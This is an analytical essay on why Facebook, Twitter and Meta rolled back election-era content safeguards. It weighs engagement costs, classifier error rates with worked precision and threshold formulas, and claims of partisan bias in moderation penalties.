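The work began when Facebook surveyed users on whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world." Posts that Facebook's ranking showed to many people were more likely to be rated bad. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes an internal analysis that found this pattern especially in the top one or two percent of posts by reach.

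Facebook could not survey people about every post, so the team trained a model on the survey answers to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. In the first experiment, the team demoted those posts. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the "results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," so the team tried a different approach.

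In the second experiment, the team demoted more posts, each less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

A weak demotion loses less engagement than a strong one because more people still see the post. Suppose a post scores 10 and most of its competitors score between 4 and 9. If Facebook cuts the score by 80 percent, to 2, hardly anyone sees the post. If it cuts the score by 20 percent, to 8, the post drops a few places and most regular users still reach it. A weak demotion has the least effect on posts that start with the highest scores. Other leaked documents, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarized from a *Washington Post* report, show that some posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores. An employee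 wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied to the *Times* that no feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent." That can be true without contradicting the summary, because a company can consider several factors and still let one decide a close case. Osborne also referred to time spent, whereas the reason given in the summary was sessions.

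The *Times* does not report how much the first version reduced sessions or how much objectionable content the second one left in place. Without those figures, nobody outside Facebook can say whether the company gave up a large benefit to avoid a tiny loss or the reverse. Neither version was a break-glass measure, but the case does show that a safeguard meant for ordinary use had to have an acceptable effect on sessions, and that the team redesigned it until it did.

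### The limit on group invitations

For one emergency measure, the public has actual percentages. They come from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, the leaked draft by House investigators that Jackson co-wrote. In an internal assessment, Facebook staff estimated what happened when the company capped the number of group invitations a person could send:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
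|---|---|
| Confirmed invitations | 16 to 29 percent lower |
| People joining groups | 3 to 5 percent lower |
| Groups active each day | 1 to 2 percent lower |
| The "downstream metrics that we care most about" | no statistically significant effect |

The loss shrinks at each step from invitations to new members to active groups. Most of the missing invitations would not have produced a new member, or else people joined groups without them. The effect on active groups was small. But the staff could not detect any benefit either, so on these figures a permanent cap looks like a loss with no benefit in return.

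That conclusion depends on how well the assessment could detect a benefit. The cap had stopped about 400 people from sending more invitations to the original Stop the Steal group on November 4, and 250 the next day. The assessment described this as anecdotal evidence that the measure slowed fast-growing problematic groups. The investigators count 321 Stop the Steal groups between Election Day and the end of November. A change in a few hundred groups could easily disappear in an average over all the groups on Facebook, while a drop in invitations shows up across the platform. A company that compares the two will tend to notice the lost invitations and miss the safety benefit, even if everyone involved is careful about safety.

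Facebook lifted the invitation cap on December 16, 2020, restored it after the Capitol attack, and later lifted it again. It told the investigators that it completed the assessment in February 2021, so the assessment cannot explain the first rollback. Jackson writes that Facebook withdrew some of its group measures after a study found a high tradeoff between group growth and harm reduction. That account fits only the second rollback. Also that February, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked for the rollback of every break-glass measure on groups because the measures were slowing growth. The company decided to reserve the invitation cap for emergencies.

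But the growth team did not get everything it wanted. Facebook kept its limits on recommending new groups and civic groups, which it would presumably have dropped too if growth had been its only consideration.

Executives had discussed this tension openly for months. In an email about slowing the largest civic groups before the election, Guy Rosen mentioned "the usual growth vs. integrity tension" and added that Tom Alison, a vice president of engineering, was very supportive of the idea. A policy executive, Andy O'Connell, recalled an earlier case in which 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups with vaccine misinformation, an average of 140 each. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had given a "hard 'no'" to limiting them, but O'Connell did not remember her reason.

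### Twitter's quote prompt

Twitter published figures for its own temporary safeguard while the safeguard was still running. In October 2020, it began prompting users who pressed the retweet button to write a quote tweet instead, which is a repost with their own comment. Users could skip the comment by pressing "retweet" again, though Entrepreneur reported that some did not realize this.

Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported on November 12 that retweets had fallen by 23 percent and quote tweets had risen by 26 percent, a combined drop of 20 percent. Twitter presented this as a success because less sharing meant that misleading information spread more slowly. It said it would leave the prompt in place "for now" while it studied the effects. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reported that a change introduced as temporary would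 stay.

The three percentages together imply how rare quote tweets had been. If *R* is the number of retweets before the change and *Q* the number of quote tweets, then

0.77*R* + 1.26*Q* = 0.80(*R* + *Q*)

and *R* is about 15 times *Q*. Because Twitter rounded its percentages, the true ratio could differ noticeably, but the picture is clear enough. Of every 100 shares before the prompt, about 94 were retweets and 6 were quote tweets. Afterwards there were about 72 retweets and 8 quote tweets. For every new comment the prompt produced, more than ten retweets disappeared. Its main effect was that people shared less.

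Twitter ended the prompt on December 16. In an update to the same post, it said the prompt had not added context, because 45 percent of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment* quotes another statement, in which Twitter said the 20 percent decrease in sharing had "offset" the rise in quote tweets. Five weeks earlier, Twitter had credited the same decrease with slowing misinformation.

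One explanation is that Twitter had two aims and judged the prompt by a different one each time. It had wanted people to think before they shared, and one-word comments are poor evidence of thought. But someone who decided not to share may have thought harder than someone who added a one-word comment, and Twitter's figures on comments don't include people who shared nothing. Twitter did not mention revenue or visits. Its percentages also appear to compare sharing before and after the change, without a control group, and the weeks around a presidential election are unusual on any social network.

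As another election measure, Twitter stopped showing trending topics in its "For You" section unless staff had added an explanation. User reports about trends and the tweets within them fell significantly, according to the company. Twitter dropped the requirement anyway, saying it had limited the number and range of trends and made the section less relevant to many people.

### Whether the loss lasts

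All these tests lasted weeks or months, but a permanent safeguard would run for years. If people come to prefer a better feed, a loss in the first month could turn into a gain. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 participants, mostly from large platforms, to look for evidence of this. Participants generally believed that giving weight to quality in ranking often makes people more likely to keep using a platform in the long run. The published evidence is more limited but includes two striking cases.

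In an experiment it called the "minimal integrity holdout," Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the feed ranking of a random group of users. The biggest effects came from removing the terms that penalized clickbait and "ad farms," which are pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. If Facebook had run the test for only a month, it would have scrapped safeguards that were good for its business over two years.

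YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style." Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. These figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

Facebook's "nicer news feed" began giving extra weight to NEQ scores on November 7, 2020. According to the House investigators' draft, Facebook reduced the extra weight to 75 percent of full strength on December 1 and removed it on December 10. It therefore ran at full strength for just over three weeks. YouTube's watch time was still down about that long after its own change. If engagement on Facebook had followed the same course, the company would have seen it fall and withdrawn the measure before it rose again. A temporary safeguard can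 therefore make the losses from a permanent one look larger than they would be.

But neither case transfers easily to election misinformation. Clickbait disappoints people who click on it, so they may gradually come back to a feed with less of it, whereas a false story about stolen ballots may satisfy a reader who wants to believe it. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that low quality and high engagement go together most strongly in political and health content, where most break-glass measures applied. Engagement may therefore be least likely to recover in the long term in the areas where safer ranking initially reduces it most.

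Sigerson and colleagues add two reasons for caution. They found broad agreement that a change's long-run effect usually has the same sign as its short-run effect. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would match those made after two months in 95 percent of cases. They also think published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories. But they say reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Besides the two cases above, they cite a Facebook experiment that filtered out irrelevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The review shares several authors and examples with its 2024 predecessor, so it is not an independent confirmation.

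A company that trusts short tests is usually right, but it is more likely to be wrong about the quality of its feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. A team that proposes a quality safeguard must therefore show its results during the period when the safeguard looks worst.

Some safeguards don't reduce engagement, even at first. Facebook used to give an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like in ranking, and employees argued for years over the tradeoff between safety and engagement. When Facebook cut that weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab.

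Researchers outside the companies have since run a test on political content. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to try five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, similar to the NEQ boost, and another demoted insults and outrage. Averaged over all five, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X.

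These changes are small, and given the one-month half-life, nearly all of the effect should have appeared within six months. Still, the paper's subtitle claim of less polarization "without sacrificing engagement" is slightly overstated, because users spent less time on two of the three platforms and reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what publishers posted.

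Publishers' responses could raise or lower the long-run loss of engagement and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that in 2019 a Polish political party told Facebook researchers it had gone from half negative posts to 80 percent because of the 2018 ranking change. A permanent safeguard might lead parties and publishers to post less negative material, which would eventually give users better posts to choose from. They have little reason to change if they expect the safeguard to end in a few weeks.

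A temporary measure can have effects that outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign aimed at users. The campaign changed users' behavior, the recommendation software learned from the new behavior, and the platform was more engaging afterwards. Because the experiment tested a campaign rather than a demotion, it is little help in estimating the size of Facebook's costs, but it undermines the assumption that a rollback returns a platform to its earlier state.

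### Whether the cost caused the rollbacks

The documents show that some safeguards reduced use. Stepanov's memo and the growth team's request in February make it reasonable to infer that this loss caused the main rollback in December 2020. However, no public document records anyone deciding that December to switch off a measure because it reduced use.

Some evidence also supports Facebook's own explanation, that it changed the measures when the signals on its platform changed. The company compared the measures to closing all of a town's roads in response to a temporary threat, according to Riley's *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (2021). The House investigators found that Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by the beginning of December. After its target date of December 8, the company rolled back at least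 34 of the 63 measures. But it repeatedly extended several of those aimed at incitement because staff were still worried about violent comments. Facebook would have had no reason to extend them if it cared only about recovering engagement. The investigators put more weight on fear of reprisal from the political right than on revenue.

The explanations are compatible. A fall in incitement may have removed Facebook's reason to accept a loss it had disliked all along. That loss would explain why the measures were temporary from the start, and Facebook would have ended them in December rather than March because of signals that incitement had fallen.

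More disclosure from Facebook could help considerably in showing whether lost engagement and revenue or falling signals of incitement drove the rollbacks. Facebook has already given the House committee a list of all 63 measures with their dates. It has not provided the estimated effect of each measure on sessions, time spent, MSI, advertising revenue and harmful posts, or the notes from the meetings where executives decided to end it. If lost engagement and revenue drove the rollbacks, then among measures that reduced harm by similar amounts, Facebook should have ended those with the largest losses first and kept those with the smallest. If the signals drove them, the dates should follow the fall in incitement regardless of those losses. The records would still not show how much engagement and revenue Facebook would have lost by making the safeguards permanent. To measure that, Facebook would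 have needed to leave them on for a random group of users after December, and it has never said whether it did.

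## Classifier error and the legitimate speech it suppresses

Even a safeguard that didn't reduce visits to Facebook would still suppress some posts that break no rule. Those mistakes harm users, which gives the company a better public reason than revenue for keeping a safeguard temporary. The strength of that reason depends on how often the classifiers are wrong, which changes with the amount of harmful material on the platform.

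### One classifier, two months

Suppose a hypothetical classifier screens a million posts, catching 80 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Harmful posts make up 1 percent of the total in a quiet month and 5 percent in a crisis.

| | Quiet month | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate posts | 990,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 8,000 | 40,000 |
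| Legitimate posts flagged | 19,800 | 19,000 |
| Precision | 29% | 68% |

The classifier sounds accurate, but in the quiet month about seven in ten of the posts it flags are legitimate. Legitimate posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the harmful ones. In general, if *s* is the share of posts that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate posts that it wrongly flags, then

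precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

The table supports stricter settings in a crisis because the platform stops five times as many harmful posts, while the number of people whose posts it wrongly suppresses hardly changes.

For some kinds of post, the quiet month is worse than the table suggests. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.2 percent, the invented classifier would have a precision of about 7 percent. (Meta's prevalence is a share of views rather than of posts, so the comparison is rough.)

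The crisis column may overstate the classifier's precision because it is calculated using the same error rate for both months. In a crisis, many more people quote, mock or report the dangerous claims, and their posts resemble those that make the claims sincerely. The extra errors alone are unlikely to reverse the result, since the classifier would have to flag more than 10 percent of legitimate posts, five times its usual rate, before its precision in the crisis fell to 29 percent.

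The assumed jump in prevalence from 1 percent to 5 is a bigger problem. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, the leaked draft by House investigators, reports that violence and incitement on Facebook rose after Election Day by as much as 45 percent on some counts. A rise of that size takes prevalence from 1 percent to 1.45, and precision from 29 percent to only 37. A platform-wide average can hide much sharper spikes in particular groups or topics, where a company could still justify a stricter setting. But if 45 percent is about right for the whole platform, better precision was a minor part of the case for the emergency settings. Most of the case has to rest on the view that each dangerous post did more damage that November than it would have in an ordinary month.

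### How sure the platform should be

A simple rule combines the classifier's uncertainty with the amount of damage. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *H* the harm it does if it is harmful and spreads, and *C* the cost of suppressing it if it is legitimate. Leaving the post alone has an expected harm of *pH*. Suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The platform should act when the first is larger:

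*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

If letting a harmful post spread is as bad as suppressing a legitimate one (*H* = *C*), the platform should act on any post that is more likely than not to be harmful. If it is nine times as bad, the platform should act on any post with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful.

| Harm of a harmful post spreading, compared with the cost of suppressing a legitimate one | Act above |
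|---|---|
| One-nineteenth as bad | 95% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 25% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% |

The classifier scored the Pennsylvania woman's post at 72 percent for incitement, which is above the threshold in the last three rows. A neighbor's similarly worded post about the same counting hall scores 30 percent. The platform leaves that post alone if it treats both errors as equally bad, but suppresses it if it treats missing incitement as three times as bad as suppressing legitimate speech.

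A crisis gives platforms two separate reasons to lower the threshold. First, *H* may rise, because a call to come armed is more dangerous when a crowd is gathering. Second, a classifier trained on data from a quiet month understates the probability that a post is harmful in a crisis. Suppose 1 percent of the posts in its training data were harmful, and it gives a post a 30 percent chance of being harmful. If 5 percent of posts are now harmful, and harmful and legitimate posts otherwise look the same as before, the correct probability for that post is about 69 percent.

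*C* can also rise. When YouTube ended its removals, it argued that open debate matters most during an election. On that view, suppressing a legitimate political post does more damage in November than in June. If *H* and *C* both triple, the threshold does not change. Rosen and YouTube could agree on every fact about a classifier and still choose different thresholds, because they disagree about whether *H* or *C* rises more.

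The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a company's values from its threshold. Facebook raised the threshold for its hate-speech demotion from 50 percent to 70 when it made the measure permanent in December 2020. If the classifier's scores are sound probabilities, Facebook first treated wrongly demoting a post and letting a hateful one spread as equally bad, then treated the wrongful demotion as more than twice as bad. That change is defensible for a calmer month. It also shows that the rule yields a threshold for ordinary times rather than a reason to switch the classifier off. Anyone who attributes a complete rollback to classifier error has to explain why a higher threshold would not have been enough.

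In Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, former investigators for the House committee write that platforms weigh false positives against missed harm "almost entirely behind closed doors." They want Congress to lead a public discussion of the tradeoff. The formula can't settle that discussion, because *H* and *C* are partly moral judgments and no one has measured either.

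The formula also treats every post separately, so it doesn't account for unfairness between users. If a classifier is worse at one language or dialect, its mistakes will repeatedly affect the same people. A user who loses ten posts in a hundred because of how her community talks has a much larger complaint than a user who loses one in a hundred at random, even if the platform's overall precision is identical.

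### Proportional demotion

The rule so far allows only two choices, to act on a post or leave it alone. Proportional demotion, a break-glass measure, instead reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

Demoting posts on a sliding scale makes sense if large effects are disproportionately bad. An author who loses a tenth of her readers barely notices, but losing all of them silences her, and a false claim may do most of its damage only once it spreads widely. If the harm from a false post and the harm from suppressing a legitimate one were both proportional to the number of readers gained or lost, each further bit of demotion would do as much good and as much harm as the last, so the platform should either suppress a post completely or leave it alone.

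One way to express this is to let both grow with the square of the effect. If the platform removes a share *d* of a post's reach, the expected harm that remains is *pH*(1 − *d*)² and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Cd*². Their sum is smallest when

*d* = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

If *H* = *C*, then *d* = *p*, which is Facebook's measure. If *H* is nine times *C*, a post with a 10 percent chance of being harmful should lose half its reach. Facebook's staff may never have reasoned this way, and squares are only one possible choice, but the formula shows that proportional demotion follows from treating the two mistakes as equally bad and large effects as much worse than small ones.

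The practical reason for the measure was that Facebook's classifiers were poor. Their recall, the share of harmful posts that a classifier catches, was far below the 80 percent in the invented example. In an email thread quoted in the House investigators' draft, an employee wrote that Facebook took automatic action at 95 percent precision and caught about 1 percent of hate speech that way. To catch even 10 percent, the company would have had to accept precision below 25 percent.

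Out of every 10,000 hateful posts, the strict setting removes about 100, along with roughly five legitimate posts. The looser setting catches 1,000 but also flags more than 3,000 legitimate posts. Deleting those 3,000 would be hard to defend unless a hateful post is at least three times as bad as a wrongful deletion. Reducing their reach by a quarter is easier to defend. The employee thought that demoting posts at low precision could catch up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook's harsher measures did. A colleague called the method "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence."

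A twentyfold increase from 1 percent would still catch only 20 percent of the hate speech. To catch most of it, the company would have had to lower the threshold for action even further and act on posts that the software flagged with little confidence. Jackson draws the same conclusion from the internal messages.

Proportional demotion makes each mistake smaller but no less frequent. If the scores are accurate, three-quarters of the posts that score 25 percent are legitimate, and they lose a quarter of their reach just as the hateful ones do. Users would also find these losses harder to detect than a post's disappearance, because someone who reaches 900 people instead of 1,200 will probably assume that the post was dull.

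The same employee pointed out that missed posts distort other penalties. Before the election, Facebook lowered the threshold for removing a group from five violations, or "strikes," to three. If its software detected only 1 percent of violations, a group with three strikes might have committed 300. Facebook's tools could therefore be far too lenient with some users even while they wrongly penalized others.

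Facebook phased in proportional demotion for hate speech and graphic violence, starting at a quarter of full strength on October 20, doubling that two days later and reaching full strength on October 28. It halved the measure on December 2 and withdrew it the next day. Jackson writes that executives hesitated to demote posts on low-confidence scores and gradually relented. According to the draft he co-wrote, Zuckerberg at first limited the strength of the demotion because of its effect on MSI, Facebook's measure of comments, shares and reactions, and later allowed full strength only as an emergency measure. These accounts may both be true, because a poor classifier adds to the loss of engagement by demoting legitimate posts that people might have commented on.

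### Meta's figures for its own mistakes

The best public evidence on the size of the problem comes from Meta, though it covers removals rather than demotions. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, conceded that its "error rates are too high" in a blog post quoted in Northeastern University's *Meta says its moderating too harshly*. Then, in January 2025, as Meta relaxed its rules in a politically charged overhaul, it said it had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024 and estimated that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and adds that it excludes action against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that rate would mean 200,000 to 400,000 possible mistakes daily.

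Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship," but Meta gave no examples of overreach and no data on error rates when it announced the changes, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The estimate of one to two errors in ten removals is a wide range, and a single estimate for all removals can't show which rules, languages or tools produced the errors. A regulator or a user would need to know that to judge whether the remedy fitted the problem.

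Meta responded mostly by enforcing less. It switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the confidence thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. By the end of March 2025, it reported half as many mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent on a weekly basis.

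These are reductions in the number of mistakes, which a company can achieve simply by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell 54 percent, from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. If a platform removes half as many posts with the same precision, its mistaken removals also fall by half.

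Meta first published a worldwide precision figure in December 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, which is the low end of the estimate for December 2024. The earlier figures for improvement covered only the United States, so precision there may have risen more than the worldwide figure suggests, but the public can't check. By mid-2026, precision was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

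Meta prefers to report mistaken removals as a share of everything people post, which it puts at less than 0.1 percent for the third quarter of 2025. That figure is true and reassuring to someone who posts occasionally, but users posted hundreds of billions of items. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* cites Meta's own counts of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

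The method behind the precision figure is reasonable but limited. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted on, has people label each one as violating or not, and uses the labels to estimate the share of its actions that were correct. Two people may review the same post, with a third to break ties. The measurement covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. Reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so a correct removal under a bad rule counts as a success. If Meta narrows a rule, some posts it used to remove become legitimate by definition.

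A platform can easily achieve high precision by acting only on the clearest cases, as Facebook did when it caught 1 percent of hate speech at 95 percent precision. To show that it has reduced errors without letting more harm through, a company would also have to publish recall. Social Media Today made a similar criticism of Meta's figures for early 2025, which cover what the company acted on but not what it missed.

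Prevalence fills part of the gap, because Meta estimates how much violating material users still see. Overall it reports little change since January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
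| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence tripled in a year and a half, but the true rise is probably smaller because Meta changed how reviewers label the samples partway through. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence that year. Still, in two of the quarters Meta attributed at least part of the increase to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, which confirms the tradeoff in the threshold rule and which Meta had little incentive to admit. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, and Meta attributed this to a spike in March. Engadget's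 *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* said Meta was presenting the results as a victory.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's figures, which show stable prevalence for most categories, because the two organizations may be counting different things. Hateful comments can multiply under posts that few people see, and Meta has stopped treating some insults against gay people and women as violations.

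### Whose posts come down

Percentages don't show whom the mistakes affect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to a report that same week that some of those errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. In a companion piece, EFF listed others who had long complained of over-enforcement, including artists, advocates for sex workers and for Palestinians, and political groups. A classifier that learns to associate a topic with violations can easily penalize the people who discuss it most.

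A *Guardian* investigation published in November 2026, based on interviews with Meta employees, describes more recent cases. Meta had begun deploying more advanced AI moderation that March while cutting its human teams. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees said the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale* mentions irony, local references and ambiguous phrases as typical sources of error.

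The restrictions that researchers recorded included the suspension of an account belonging to No Kings, a movement opposed to Trump, just before the US midterm elections, and a wave of deletions of European accounts about reproductive health and LGBTQ+ issues. In the days before Brazil's presidential runoff, Instagram restricted or removed accounts that supported President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Meta replied that most of its removals in Brazil complied with court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). If so, many of the Brazilian cases were not classifier errors. Meta employees said that algorithm changes after October 2023 had greatly reduced the visibility of Palestinian content. Meta denied treating users differently because of their politics.

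*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. That is more than six times the earlier monthly rate. The increase may partly reflect better monitoring, and a few hundred cases can't establish an error rate when Meta removes so much. But they do show that the mistakes, if they are mistakes, can cluster around elections and contested subjects, where wrongly suppressing a post does the most damage.

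An appeal should limit that damage, but it takes time, and a post about tomorrow's vote is little use if it is restored next week. Meta says that users can challenge its decisions, but employees told the *Guardian* that this had become harder. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI.

None of these cases comes from the break-glass measures. Most of those measures demoted content without sending users a notice they could screenshot and complain about, so the lack of documented victims in 2020 is weak evidence that there were none.

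Companies sometimes cite possible false positives to reject a safeguard before trying it. In 2020, after Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by," Twitter's safety staff drafted a policy against coded calls for violence. Del Harvey, the vice president in charge, blocked it because a phrase such as "locked and loaded" could refer to self-defense. Former committee investigators report in Just Security that the phrase appeared in only a small fraction of the hundreds of tweets behind the draft, and that staff suspected she wanted to avoid controversy. Whatever her motive, one ambiguous phrase was a poor reason to abandon the whole policy when Twitter could have removed that phrase.

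Better classifiers would weaken the case for temporary safeguards. If the hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of legitimate posts instead of 2 percent, its precision in the quiet month would rise from 29 percent to 80 percent, making a permanent setting much easier to defend. Meta says that in its latest tests the new AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. It also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. But a 13 percent reduction in mistakes is far smaller than the tenfold reduction in the example, and an average can hide the languages in which the software performs worst, which is where employees say the problems are. Automation also lets one fault affect many posts at once. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled false positives across Meta's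 platforms.

### Limits that don't have to guess

Classifier errors are a reason not to leave a classifier-based safeguard permanently at its emergency setting. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to content-neutral limits, such as a cap on group invitations, a requirement to open a link before sharing it, or WhatsApp's limits on forwarding. These limits don't depend on classifying posts as legitimate or harmful, so they can't misclassify a legitimate post.

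These safeguards still affect legitimate users. Under the threshold rule, if 1 percent of posts are harmful, a limit that applies to every post is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents per harmful post is more than 99 times the harm it does per legitimate post. Requiring one extra click might meet that threshold, but a ban on resharing almost certainly wouldn't. Limits on unusual behavior do better because they don't affect most people. Few users ever want to send more than 100 invitations to a group, but those who do include people organizing flood relief as well as people organizing a riot.

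Facebook used blunt limits partly because its classifiers were failing. It kept both new groups and civic groups out of recommendations because it was poor at detecting dangerous groups. The exclusion of civic groups combines a blunt limit with a classifier, since software has to decide which groups are civic, and it shows how much error Facebook would accept in a permanent safeguard. Of the civic group recommendations that users saw, 14.6 percent were for groups that Facebook later removed for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 percent for other groups. About 85 percent of the civic recommendations that Facebook gave up were therefore for groups that it had found no reason to remove.

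The definition of a civic group made this worse for some groups. By at least one of Facebook's measures, a group counted as civic if more than a tenth of the posts its members had viewed or written in the past week were about civic matters, and it then stayed civic "for life." During the protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020, neighborhood groups suddenly turned to politics. A group that discussed the protests for one week could still be excluded from recommendations five years later, even if its posts since then had been about lost pets.

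Facebook made this measure permanent anyway. The harm to each group was modest, because people could still search for it or accept an invitation, and the rule above allows a platform to act on weak evidence when *C* is small. But a company that permanently accepts an error rate of up to 85 percent in one safeguard can't cite classifier error as a general reason for withdrawing the others.

Facebook withdrew some safeguards that barely depended on classifiers. The invitation cap did not involve evaluating anyone's speech. The virality circuit breaker could hold back a new local newspaper, but it did not require estimating whether a story was false. John Hegeman, the head of the news feed, wanted to make the circuit breaker permanent, according to the House investigators' draft, but Facebook switched it off on December 10.

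## Political backlash and the charge of bias

Facebook's virality circuit breaker applied the same rule to every unfamiliar website. But if one party's supporters share more links to such sites, the rule slows more of their posts, and the party's politicians can call it biased. A company that fears that charge could withdraw a safeguard even if it worked well and had few downsides.

### How a neutral rule produces unequal penalties

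Suppose a platform penalizes everyone who shares more than a certain number of links to low-quality news sites in a month. Supporters of party A share four such links on average, and supporters of party B share one. In both parties, most people share few links and a small number share many. If sharing follows an exponential curve, which is a simple pattern of this kind, then

proportion penalized = *e*^(−*T*/*m*)

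where *T* is the limit and *m* is the party's average.

| Limit | Party A penalized | Party B penalized | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 78% | 37% | About 2 |
| 2 links | 61% | 14% | About 4.5 |
| 4 links | 37% | 2% | About 20 |

Party A's supporters share four times as many bad links in every row, yet the ratio of penalties ranges from 2 to 20. Nobody could tell from the ratio alone whether the platform had treated the parties differently. Raising the limit spares people in both parties but makes the remaining penalties more lopsided. If a company relaxes its rules to placate party A, that party's supporters may make up an even larger share of the people it still penalizes.

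After the 2020 election, Twitter suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag more often than users who had shared a pro-Biden one. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a study of these suspensions that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They randomly sampled 9,000 people from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half the sample had used #Trump2020 at least once, and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

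The researchers also measured the quality of the news each group had shared in the month before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news categories. Because critics accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

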